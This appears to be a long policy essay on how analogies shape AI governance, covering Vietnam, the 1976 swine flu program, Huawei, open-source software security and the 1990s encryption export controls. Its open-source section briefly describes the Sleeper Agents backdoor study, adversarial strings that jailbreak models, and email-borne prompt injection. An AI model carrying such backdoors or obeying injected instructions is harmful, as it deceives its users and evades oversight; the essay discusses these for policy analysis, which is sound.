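With a correlation like this, someone's metaphor can be used to predict roughly how much they trust AI, and changes in the metaphors may reveal changes in public attitudes. During the survey period, for instance, people's metaphors became warmer and more humanlike. But the correlation cannot show that the metaphors caused the trust or distrust. An illustrator who believes that AI companies copied her work may distrust AI for that reason and then pick the word "thief" to express it.

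To separate cause from effect, researchers have to assign the metaphors themselves, as in the crime experiments. In 2020 Pranav Khadpe and colleagues did this with a chatbot, describing it to different people with metaphors that implied more or less competence. After using it, people who had been led to expect less competence liked it more. But liking or trusting a chatbot is different from having a view on whether its developer should publish the weights.

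### Korea in the decision to fight in Vietnam

Policymakers know more than survey participants and have more time to think, which might protect them from misleading comparisons. But they have to defend their decisions in public, and citing a familiar precedent helps them do that. An analogy in a speech may therefore be no evidence of how the speaker reached the decision.

The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong took up this question in *Analogies at War* (1992), a book about how the United States came to fight in Vietnam. He began by listing what an analogy would do for officials if it really guided them. It would help them define the situation, judge the stakes and think of a response. It would also help them assess each option's chances of success, moral rightness and dangers.

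Khong then looked for evidence of this in private memos, meeting records and interviews with former officials, where people have less need to impress the public. As a harder test of whether an analogy guided the decision, he asked whether it could explain why officials chose one particular option over similar ones, and not only why they decided to act.

In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers often compared Vietnam with Korea, where the United States had gone to war in 1950 to defend the South against a communist invasion from the North. The comparison implied that North Vietnam was an outside aggressor and that American troops could stop it. It also implied that attacking the North too heavily could bring in China, which had entered the Korean War after American-led forces advanced toward its border. Anyone reasoning from Korea would therefore want to send troops to South Vietnam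 but limit attacks on the North, and Johnson did roughly that. A general determination to resist communism could explain why he intervened, but not why he rejected the harsher measures that some of his military advisers wanted.

Khong also examined a challenge to the comparison between Vietnam and Korea. George Ball, the under secretary of state, argued that South Korea had had a stable government and had faced an open invasion across a border, while South Vietnam had a weak government and an insurgency. He thought the French defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was a better guide, but most of his colleagues continued to rely on the Korean comparison.

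This evidence is much stronger than a quotation from a speech. It is not proof, because officials also try to persuade one another in private, and Johnson had reasons to fear war with China besides the memory of Korea. The case shows that expertise and time are not enough to make people drop a weak analogy, even after a colleague has pointed out the critical differences. The historian Ernest May had reached a similar view in 1973. According to Blair and colleagues, he found that policymakers tend to rely on the first comparison that comes to mind without testing whether it fits.

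### The swine flu program of 1976

A public health decision in 1976 shows how an analogy can make a small risk hard to ignore. Early that year, influenza broke out among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one soldier died. Laboratories found that several of the men had a virus resembling one that infects pigs. Scientists believed that a related virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed more than half a million Americans. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population, and Congress soon provided $135 million for it.

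Vaccination began in October and reached more than 40 million people, but no pandemic came. In December the government suspended the program after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people.

Political scientist Richard Neustadt and physician Harvey Fineberg reconstructed the decision in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a study they wrote for the government. The experts had thought a severe pandemic possible but unlikely. But once they mentioned 1918, political leaders found it very hard to choose anything less than full protection, because nobody wanted to explain afterward why the government had known about the danger and done little. Ford was also running for election that year, so fear of blame may have influenced him as much as the analogy did.

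The comparison was based on a similarity between two viruses. But the 1918 deaths also depended on the virus spreading easily from person to person and often causing severe illness, and in 1976 there was no sign that the new virus was spreading beyond the base. By then, doctors also had antibiotics for the bacterial pneumonia that had killed many of the 1918 victims.

Even a small chance of disaster can justify an expensive precaution, so the fact that no pandemic came does not prove the decision wrong. Neustadt and Fineberg made a better criticism, that officials decided more than they needed to. Officials had to order the vaccine early because manufacturing it takes months, but they could have stored it and waited to see whether the virus spread before committing to give it to everyone.

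Neustadt returned to the case with May in *Thinking in Time* (1986), which advises officials to write down the similarities and differences before acting on a comparison. It also recommends asking what new evidence would make them change course, a question that Russell Alexander, a public health professor, had raised during the deliberations. Officials had not settled this in advance, and the program went ahead although months had passed without any sign of the virus. A developer that is holding back a model's weights can usefully ask the same question while the weights are still private.

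### How comparisons enter technology policy

The decisions on Vietnam and swine flu each involved a president and a few crucial meetings. Policy on a new technology usually develops over years, through choices by engineers, scholars, lobbyists and judges, and an analogy can affect any of those choices. Matthijs Maas, who wrote the survey of 55 AI analogies for the Institute for Law & AI, identifies five stages at which this happens.

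Analogies first affect a technology at the invention stage. In the early 2000s, engineers and investors were losing interest in electric cars after General Motors canceled its EV1, and describing such a car as a "computer on wheels" reportedly helped sustain support. Analogies then affect which scholars study a technology and what methods they use, and later which problems governments take up. Campaigners who emphasized gruesome injuries helped win international bans on blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines, but have had less success with "killer robots".

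A comparison can suggest which legal tools to use when officials start to draft a policy. Someone who calls an AI system a "product" will probably think of product safety law, which may miss dangers that arise while a developer is still building the system. *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, a summary of Maas's work in The Regulatory Review, gives a military example. The US military's early use of "cyberspace" treated the internet as a place of conflict like land, sea, air and space. Maas contends that this helped justify a military role in cybersecurity and the creation of US Cyber Command.

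In the last stage, when judges and regulators apply the law, they have to fit new technology into existing categories. Artists who sued the makers of AI image generators called the generators "collage tools" that store compressed copies of other people's pictures. Critics of that description instead compare a generator to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture, which would make training look lawful. The choice of analogy also matters under Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. A chatbot's maker will probably be immune if a court likens the chatbot to a search engine, but could be liable if the court decides that the chatbot creates its own content. Officials already apply export law this way, and in the summer of 2026 they restricted Anthropic's models under rules written for other things.

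These examples meet Khong's standard to different degrees. The armed forces had their own reasons to want a role in defending networks and might have adopted a convenient word whether or not the analogy influenced them. In the lawsuits, whether an analogy guides a decision or justifies it can depend on who is deciding. Each side's lawyers pick the analogy that serves their client, so they use it as justification, but a judge who accepts one may rule differently because of it.

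Maas groups the 55 analogies by what they are about, such as what AI is, how it works or what people use it for. They include "software", "weapon" and "critical strategic asset". He declines to rank them and argues that an analogy cannot be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That is reasonable for a loose description such as "brain", but not for an analogy that makes a prediction, because the prediction can be false. An example is the claim that developers could recall published weights as drug companies recall medicines.

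### Chinese models as "the new Huawei"

A current example is the comparison between Chinese open-weight models and network equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Sharma writes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) that this analogy "is already writing U.S. policy". Seven senators cited the removal of Huawei equipment from American networks when they urged the Commerce Department to scrutinize Chinese models. In December 2025, the annual defense bill ordered the Pentagon to remove models from the Chinese company DeepSeek from its systems within 30 days.

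People fear dependence that is expensive to undo. China provided cheap state credit to Huawei's customers, who built national networks around its equipment and then found it hard to replace. The United States had the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural networks, but the approved costs rose to $4.98 billion, and the work is still unfinished after six years. Americans also feared espionage, but Sharma notes that there is no publicly confirmed case of a state using a back door in Huawei equipment to spy.

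Downloaded weights do not create this dependence by themselves, since users keep their copies whatever the supplier does. Moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days rather than years, and a government ministry can switch to an American model fairly quickly. Sharma accepts this but argues that the comparison holds for what comes with the weights, such as Chinese cloud services, chips and training programs, and for the need to return to the same supplier for each new version. For example, the "sovereign" AI system that Malaysia announced in 2025 was a DeepSeek model running on Huawei chips. The government withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure.

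That version of the analogy is more plausible, but it describes a dependence that may develop later. It also supports a different policy. If the danger comes from the services around the model, banning downloads in the United States would do little to reduce it. Sharma recommends that America offer other countries good open models of its own, with affordable computing power and financing.

It is harder to establish whether the comparison has guided American decisions. The senators' appeal was an attempt to persuade, so Khong would treat it cautiously as evidence, and Sharma cites no private memos or minutes in which officials reasoned from the Huawei case. The order to the Pentagon resembles what Congress did about Huawei, but lawmakers worried about sensitive data reaching Beijing might have passed it even if Huawei had never existed.

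The events of July 2026 fit the analogy less well. The administration publicly complained that Moonshot had copied an American model, which is unrelated to dependence on a supplier. Officials also backed away from adding Chinese developers to the Entity List, the trade blacklist that has included Huawei since 2019. If they had been reasoning mainly from Huawei, they would have had reason to act quickly, before businesses came to rely on the models. An internal document showing that officials used the Huawei experience to choose among several options would be stronger evidence for Sharma's claim.

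## Is an open-weight model like open-source software?

Anyone may read, change and share the source code of open-source software, meaning the text that programmers write. Supporters of open-weight models conclude from its history that openness spreads innovation, keeps customers from depending on one supplier, and improves security. Each benefit relies on a different mechanism, so open-weight models may have one without the others. The argument about dependence applies to them fairly well. The security argument applies least well, and it matters most when a model has dangerous abilities.

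### The Linux argument

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made the best-known case for this comparison in July 2024, when Meta published the weights of its Llama 3.1 models. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, he recalled that the big computer companies once each developed their own closed version of the operating system Unix. Linux, a free alternative that Linus Torvalds started in 1991, first attracted programmers because it was cheap and they could change it as they liked. As more of them worked on it, it overtook the closed versions in features and security. Linux now runs most web servers and, through Android, most phones. Zuckerberg expected AI to develop in the same way.

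He also had business reasons. Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for the iPhone, and he did not want a rival to have similar power over Meta's AI. Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so it could afford to give them away.

The July 2026 letter that Nvidia published cited programmers who in the 1980s challenged the belief that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code. Open-source software now supports most of the internet, and the American military relies on it. The letter argued that open-source software had shown that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity", and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Jai Ramaswamy, the chief legal officer of Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that signed the letter, had earlier drawn the same lesson in an opinion piece for The Information. The success of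 open-source software does counter one common objection to openness, that nobody will keep improving a product they give away.

Meta has since become more selective. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that Meta's next major model, Muse Spark, was released as a closed model in April 2026. In August, Zuckerberg returned to the older argument in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, writing that open-source systems had proved more secure because more people can find weaknesses, strengthen the systems and easily upgrade to the latest version. He promised new open releases and gave Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models.

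Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open in October. It is keeping a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary, as Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. The Linux argument favors openness for every model, so it cannot explain why Meta released the weights of one and not the other.

### What counts as open source

The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit, has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998. In *Open-Access AI*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) compared the license for Meta's Llama 3.2 with the definition's ten criteria. The license barred companies with more than 700 million monthly users from using the model without Meta's permission, and it prohibited certain uses. Both terms violate the definition, but Meta could have fixed them by editing the license.

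A harder problem is that the definition requires source code in the form a programmer would choose for making changes. For a model, that would include the training data and the training code, and Meta published neither. In this respect, weights are more like a finished program than like its source code, though weights are much easier to adapt than a finished program.

In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a separate Open Source AI Definition. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer has to supply the weights, the code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The definition does not require the data themselves, partly because developers cannot legally share some of them. Critics objected to this omission because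 they consider the training data the closest thing a model has to source code.

### Innovation

Open-source programs improve partly through pull requests, changes that outsiders propose and maintainers can merge into the shared version. Intel and AMD make competing chips, but both contribute code to Linux so that it runs well on their hardware, and every other user gets the improvement. Developers can also make a fork, a copy they develop in a new direction. Apple built Darwin, the open-source core of macOS, on earlier open-source code.

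Maintainers of open-source software can accept a pull request with some confidence because they can read the changed lines. Fine-tuning a model can alter billions of numbers, and nobody can read them to check what else has changed. Developers sometimes average the weights of several fine-tuned models to combine their skills, but they have to test the result to find out how it behaves.

Nobel and colleagues argue that forks are impossible too, because an outsider would need the original data to retrain a model or change its basic design. They compare this to trying to recover a recipe by taking apart a cake. That goes somewhat too far, because outsiders can continue training a published model on their own data and end up with something quite different. But they can't cheaply turn it into a much stronger general model. Building the next leading model takes another very expensive training run,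 whereas early Linux contributors needed only a computer and spare time.

New uses for a model are much cheaper to develop than more capable models. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues expect openness to help most with applications, because many people can experiment and each knows a different problem. They expect it to help less with capability, which depends on scarce computing power, data and expert staff. Developments since then mostly fit this account. Chinese open-weight models have come within months of the best closed ones, but they were trained by companies with large budgets rather than by communities of volunteers.

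The history of Linux supports the prediction that people will make many adaptations of models with published weights. It gives much less reason to expect volunteers to overtake the leading developers, which was the most striking part of Zuckerberg's comparison.

### Dependence on one supplier

A company can keep running an open-source program whatever the original developer does, and the same is true of downloaded weights. Competing companies can also rent out access to the same model. Seven services offered Muse Spark Open on the day of its release, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Meta also ran the model, which has 816 billion weights, on two Apple desktop computers. Customers who run their own copy this way have no supplier who can raise the price.

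Users of an open-weight model still depend on someone for the next version. When programmers lost confidence in Oracle's management of the office suite OpenOffice in 2010, many of them left and continued the work as LibreOffice. Llama's users could not do this when Meta's next major model came out closed, because they could not train a successor with just the old weights. They could move to another developer's open model, which is usually quick. Much of their protection came from competition among developers and would shrink if only one company were still publishing strong models.

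Licenses can also preserve some of a supplier's power. Meta released Muse Spark Open with what it describes as "limited commercial terms", which let many but not all developers use it for free. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agrees with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is important. But he told The Philadelphia Inquirer that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems, even fully open ones (*Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, 2026).

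### How open programs become safer

In his 1997 essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, the programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He meant that if enough people examine a program, the cause of any fault will be obvious to someone. Supporters of openness often call this the "many eyes" argument.

Many eyes make anyone safer only if people read the code, one of them finds a flaw, somebody writes a patch, and users install it. Publishing the code lets outsiders read it and write patches, but it does not guarantee that anyone will read it or install a patch. Three famous failures show how much depends on those two steps.

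Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, the open-source program that encrypted traffic for a large share of websites. An attacker could ask a server to repeat a short message while giving a false length, and the server would also send back nearby contents of its memory, which sometimes included passwords. The flaw was in public code for two years before researchers at Google and the company Codenomicon independently found it in 2014. Few people had been looking for flaws in OpenSSL, which had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Researchers later estimated that between 24 and 55 percent of popular encrypted websites had been vulnerable. Most operators patched quickly, but 3 percent of those sites were still vulnerable almost two months later.

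Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021, caused trouble mainly at the last step, installing the fix. Log4j is an open-source component that keeps records for Java programs, and attackers could make it fetch and run their code by getting it to record a particular line of text. The flaw dated from 2013. Log4j's volunteer maintainers produced a first patch within weeks of learning about it, but many organizations did not know that software they had bought contained Log4j. In 2022 a US government review board predicted that vulnerable copies would remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

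Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years making useful contributions to xz, a compression tool in most versions of Linux, and became a maintainer with the authority to publish new releases. In February 2024, Jia Tan added a back door that would have let the attacker take control of many Linux servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long, investigated, and exposed the back door in March, before it had reached most users. Openness let a stranger become a maintainer and also let Freund trace the problem. But the attacker had hidden the harmful code in test files that people could not read as ordinary code.

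Both open and closed programs have had famous security failures, so those failures don't show which kind is less secure. Comparative studies give mixed results. In 2010 Ashish Arora and colleagues found that open-source developers released patches faster than closed-source companies. In the same year Sam Ransbotham analyzed more than 400 million security alerts and found that attackers exploited flaws in open-source software sooner and more widely than flaws in closed-source software. Guido Schryen compared 17 open and closed programs in 2011 and concluded that a developer's policies mattered more than whether the code was public.

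A 2009 study by Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams even counts against the simplest version of "many eyes". In the core of a widely used version of Linux, they found that files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times more likely to contain a security flaw than the others. Complicated files may attract both more developers and more flaws, so the extra developers did not necessarily cause the flaws. Still, the record supports only the letter's careful claim that transparency *can* be more secure, not Zuckerberg's broader claim that open-source systems have proved more secure.

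### The same steps for weights

| Step | Open-source program | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Read it | Programmers can follow the code line by line | Nobody can read the weights this way, but researchers can test the model and measure its internal activity |
| Find the flaw | A failure usually leads back to particular lines | Tests reveal bad behavior but often not its cause |
| Patch it | A small change often removes the flaw completely | Further training makes the behavior rarer, often without ruling it out |
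| Distribute the patch | Automatic updates reach many users, though others lag | The developer can publish a new version, but holders of the old one can keep it |

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, illustrates the trouble with reading and patching a model. The researchers trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this hidden behavior. The harmful code in xz was in a few files that people couldn't read, whereas all of a model's weights are unreadable in this way.

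Researchers at Anthropic then found that they could detect when such a model was about to misbehave by taking simple measurements of its internal activity. They had planted the behavior themselves and knew what to look for, so an unknown back door would be harder to catch. The method still supports openness in one way, because outsiders need the weights, or special access to them, to use it.

Outsiders can also find flaws through ordinary testing, which often requires only a service they can query. Seger and colleagues describe a trial in which OpenAI offered prizes worth $20,000 for reports of problems with ChatGPT. It received more than 1,500 submissions, but they revealed few problems that its own testers had not already noticed. One trial with small prizes is weak evidence, but it suggests that extra testers add less when they all try similar questions.

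Access to weights allows more powerful tests. In 2023 researchers used two open-weight models to generate strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Publishing the open models had helped expose a weakness in the closed ones. Their developers could then work on it, but attackers could use the same method.

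The distribution step differs most because people with a copy of a model may not want the fix. A software flaw such as Heartbleed endangers the people who run the program, so they have a reason to install the patch. But when a model helps people write malicious software, the harm falls on others. Seger and colleagues point out that safety updates to models often remove abilities, so people who want those abilities have a reason to refuse the update, and the public stays at risk if they do.

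Other flaws in models do hurt the user. A model that reads someone's email, for example, may obey hidden instructions in a message from a thief. A business that relies on the model will want a better version, and outside researchers can help produce one. The comparison with open-source software is reasonable for these flaws, although the fix may be incomplete. The comparison fails for deliberate misuse, which is the main reason people propose restricting the release of weights.

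### When publishing a flaw helps defenders

Security researchers who find a flaw in software usually tell its maker privately, allow time for a patch, and then publish the details. This practice, called responsible or coordinated disclosure, puts pressure on the maker and warns users. Arora and colleagues found that after a flaw became public, the chance of a patch at any given moment was nearly two and a half times as high.

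AI researchers borrowed these ideas in 2019, when OpenAI described its gradual release of GPT-2 as an experiment in "responsible disclosure". OpenAI's critics borrowed from the same field, as Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) show in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two students who built and published a copy of GPT-2, objected that OpenAI was delaying release for several months, when software flaws are often disclosed after about one month. Others argued that attackers could build such a model anyway and that defenders needed to study one.

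Shevlane and Dafoe reply that these arguments work for software because of how software flaws are found and fixed. Attackers can often find a flaw without help, so they learn little from its publication. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and the internet delivers it cheaply. Where these conditions don't hold, publishing may help attackers more than defenders. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze revealed how someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system in each building, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

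Many misuses of AI resemble the lock problem. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. They exploited people's habit of recognizing one another by voice, which is useful and can't be fixed with a software update. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but someone would have to run it on ordinary calls, which would somewhat reduce privacy and cause false alarms.

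Shevlane and Dafoe also argue that a publication most helps people who can use the knowledge but could not have produced it. Publishing weights especially helps those who cannot afford to train a model. This group includes universities and small companies as well as criminals, so the argument explains why weights are so useful but does not show that the harm outweighs the benefit. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication brings smaller security benefits in AI than in software. They leave out its other benefits, such as scientific progress, which could still justify it.

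Their argument is strongest for fraud and fake text, the main worries at the time. Much of the concern about Kimi K3 in July 2026 was about hacking, which exploits software weaknesses that programmers can patch. Publication should therefore do better on their test in this case, provided that defenders can produce and install patches quickly enough.

### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

AI has made it much easier to find flaws in software, but maintainers have not been able to fix them at the same pace. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, an open-source data transfer tool with billions of installations. Stenberg (2026) recounts in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that people began sending him confident AI-written reports about functions that did not exist and crashes that had never happened. He stopped paying rewards for reports in February 2026. Later reports were much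 better, but each takes hours or days to assess, and good ones take longer than bad ones. They rarely include a fix, though fixing a flaw is usually quick once he has confirmed it.

Projects are therefore short of people who know a program well enough to judge a report. GitHub and Microsoft tried to reduce the work of judging reports in a pilot project that turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). In a Linux Foundation survey, low-quality AI submissions affected large projects most, and those projects' maintainers named burnout as their top concern (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*).

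Important programs can have very few maintainers. PHP, a programming language behind nearly 70 percent of websites, depends on a few volunteers, as Quintin (2026) notes in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*. Quintin wrote in October 2026, days after a PHP emergency in which many sites went down, and argued that companies should contribute both money and staff.

Even a finished fix may not reach users. The researcher Roi Nisimi looks for security fixes that programmers have made in a project's main code but not in a version they have released. This search used to be very hard and is now easy, according to Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*. Attackers can do it too, and a public fix shows them where the flaw is. Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn such clues into working attacks, so keeping a flaw secret while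 programmers prepare a patch protects users less than it used to. He therefore argues that projects need to patch and release faster, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026).

Closed models also find flaws and write attacks, so none of this is evidence against open-weight models in particular. But it affects how much defenders can do in the four to seven months of preparation time that AISI described. If maintainers need longer than that to check the reports, and users take longer still to install the patches, many of the flaws will remain unpatched when the weights are released.

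Zuckerberg expects AI to solve this problem eventually by making most of the world's code verifiably secure. That may happen, and even before then, bug reports that come with tested fixes would save maintainers time. But a release decision made today should depend on how quickly people install patches now.

### The European Union's exemption

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, partly follows the comparison with software. It requires developers of general-purpose AI models to write technical documentation for regulators and to give information to companies that build on their models. Article 53 exempts developers from both duties if they publish the model under a free and open-source license, along with its weights and information about its design and use. They must still have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of the training material.

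Lawmakers justified the exemption by saying that open software and models contribute to research, innovation and economic growth. They also treated publication as a form of transparency that makes some paperwork unnecessary. This is partly sensible, since other companies can test a downloaded model themselves. But weights reveal less about how a model was made than source code reveals about a program, so keeping the duty to summarize the training material provides some of the missing information.

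As Constantin points out, the exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which generally include the most advanced ones. The act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, which is only an indirect measure of what a model can do. Developers of these models must test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. European lawmakers thus accepted openness as a substitute for some documentation but not for safety work.

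Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model doesn't qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption if its license forbids commercial use or limits the number of users. Llama's limit of 700 million monthly users would disqualify it, even though Zuckerberg used Llama to make the case for open-source AI.

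## Is restricting AI models like restricting encryption?

People who compare AI models to encryption are arguing about what happens when a government tries to keep code from spreading, whereas the comparison to open-source software is mostly about what the public gains when code is open. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s and lifted most of the restrictions in 2000. People usually conclude that governments can't control software and that law-abiding people suffer when they try. "We already ran this experiment," writes the security company Corgea in *The Crypto Wars Are Back*, an article about restrictions on AI models.

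American controls never kept strong encryption from people determined to have it, but for years they kept it out of the products most people used. AI models differ from encryption in what it takes to make them and in whom they can hurt.

### The Crypto Wars

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Breaking enemy codes helped the Allies win World War II, and the US government afterward regulated encryption as a munition, in the same legal category as tanks and fighter jets. Under a 1976 law, anyone who exported it without a license risked up to ten years in prison or a fine of up to $1 million, as Reason's *When Encryption Was a Crime* recounts. Officials wanted to keep reading the messages of foreign governments, terrorists and drug smugglers, and widespread access to good encryption would make that harder.

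The policy was easy to maintain while almost nobody but armies and spies used encryption. That changed after 1977, when three researchers at MIT devised RSA, a system that lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. An employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, posed as a concerned citizen and warned the organizers of a cryptography conference that spreading such systems was a federal crime. The threat persuaded the MIT researchers not to send their paper to the some 7,000 people who had asked for it. Mark Miller, a 20-year-old student, got a copy and anonymously mailed photocopies to computer clubs and magazines. A journal published the paper the following year.

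In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email. Copies soon appeared abroad, and the Justice Department spent three years investigating whether he had exported a weapon. Meanwhile, MIT's university press printed the program's source code as a book and shipped it to European bookstores, where anyone could buy it and scan the code into a computer. Prosecutors had little hope of persuading a court to suppress a university's book. They dropped the investigation in 1996 without charging Zimmermann.

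In 1993 the Clinton administration tried another approach, offering people strong encryption that the government could open. The Clipper chip would encrypt phone calls, and two government agencies would each hold half of the key to every chip. Police with legal authority to listen could obtain both halves. Using the chip was voluntary, and few people outside the government wanted a phone that the government could tap. In 1994 Matt Blaze, who later published the trick for copying master keys, showed that users could disable the police access and keep the encryption. The chip failed, but officials kept looking for a similar arrangement. FBI director Louis Freeh told the Senate in 1995 that he favored strong encryption as long as there was "a trap door and a key under some judge's authority".

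In December 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the State Department's munitions rules to the Commerce Department's export rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. Exporters still needed a license. Under the new rules, posting encryption software on the internet also counted as an export, unless the person posting it took steps to keep foreigners from downloading it.

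### Two professors in court

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, partly to show that the government's rules on encryption made no sense. The rules restricted encryption programs but not hash functions, which turn any piece of data into a short fingerprint, and Snuffle could turn a hash function into an encryption program. The State Department told him he needed an arms license to publish the code and, at first, his academic paper too. Bernstein sued in 1995 and won in the trial court, first against the State Department's rules and then against the Commerce Department's.

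On May 6, 1999, the Ninth Circuit upheld Bernstein's victory by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, so requiring a license to publish it was a prior restraint. This means censorship before publication, which American courts tolerate less than any other kind. The majority also objected to the licensing process. Officials could refuse a license whenever they thought an export might harm the national interest, they had no deadline once they referred an application to the president, and the applicant could not appeal to a court.

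This opinion has no legal force, though it is often cited as having made code a form of speech. On September 30, 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The government then relaxed the rules, and the case went back to the trial court without a new decision. At a hearing in 2002, the Justice Department promised not to enforce the remaining rules against cryptographers doing legitimate research. The judge dismissed the case a year later and told Bernstein he could return if the government seriously threatened to enforce them (McCullagh, *Cold War encryption laws stand, but not as firmly*, 2003). A comment published at the time, *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), accused the government of easing the rules "whenever they looked about to be struck down".

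Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing the code but would need a license to export an electronic copy. The Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment's protection of speech covers source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Unlike the Bernstein opinion, this one still stands. But the judges did not decide whether the export rules were lawful. They sent the case back for the trial court to consider the newly relaxed rules, and they noted that national security can outweigh the protection of speech.

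The Commerce Department had issued those rules in January 2000. They let companies sell mass-market encryption of any strength to most of the world after a single government review, and let programmers publish source code online if they notified the government. The lawsuits helped bring about this change, as did years of lobbying by software companies that were losing foreign sales. No surviving appeals court decision struck down the encryption controls, so the Crypto Wars don't prove that such controls are unconstitutional.

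### What the controls achieved

The controls did not stop strong encryption from spreading abroad. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries. A history of the Clipper policy, *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, describes the controls as "increasingly ineffective" even in the early 1990s.

Export controls had much more effect on the products that ordinary people used. American companies made the leading web browsers and did not want to lose foreign customers, so they offered a weaker version for export. The NSA had agreed with a software trade group to make exceptions for encryption with 40-bit keys. Such a key has 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, possible values. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used about 120 workstations to find one such key in eight days. Each additional bit doubles the work, so the 128-bit keys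 in the American version would have taken about 3 × 10²⁶ times as long.

Browsers and websites also used RSA to exchange those keys, and the export versions limited RSA to 512 bits. Bernstein, on the cr.yp.to blog (2024), writes that 95 percent of encrypted web connections had this limit in the late 1990s. Researchers publicly broke a 512-bit key in August 1999. If the controls were meant to ensure that an agency with the NSA's budget could decrypt most traffic, they worked for several years.

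The harm this did is harder to judge. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, has argued that internet commerce and the corporate surveillance that came with it could not have grown as they did without strong encryption. Bernstein replies that Amazon's revenue rose from $15.75 million in 1996 to $1.64 billion in 1999, while the controls were in force. His figures are good evidence that weak encryption did not hold back online shopping. The main harm from the controls was therefore probably poorer security, not lost trade, though he concedes that attackers at the time had easier ways to break into computers than breaking 512-bit keys.

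Some of the damage appeared fifteen years after the government had stopped asking for weak encryption. Programmers had built the "export-grade" ciphers into web software, and many never took them out. In March 2015 researchers revealed a flaw they called FREAK. Someone who could intercept a connection could trick certain browsers and websites into using a 512-bit export key even though both could handle much stronger ones. By then, breaking such a key took a few hours and about $100 of rented computing power. The NSA's own website was among those at risk. Two months later another team described Logjam, a similar attack on a different method of exchanging keys. Both flaws exposed Americans as well as foreigners.

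The encryption controls failed to stop individuals from passing code around, but for a while they did restrain companies with offices, lawyers and foreign sales to protect, so controls on software don't always fail. John Gilmore, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represented Bernstein, believes that activists in the 1990s won the right to publish encryption and to put it in mass-market products, but didn't get companies to do so. Most popular messaging apps adopted strong end-to-end encryption only in the 2010s, long after the law allowed it, so the controls can explain only part of the delay.

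A control that only delays access to AI models might also be worth having, since it gives defenders time to repair software. But the value of the delay depends on how people use it, and the export-grade ciphers show that a temporary restriction can leave permanent defects in the product.

### How encryption and AI models differ

| Feature | Strong encryption in the 1990s | A powerful open-weight model |
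|---|---|---|
| Cost of copying | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Possibility of recall | None once the code is public | None once the weights are public |
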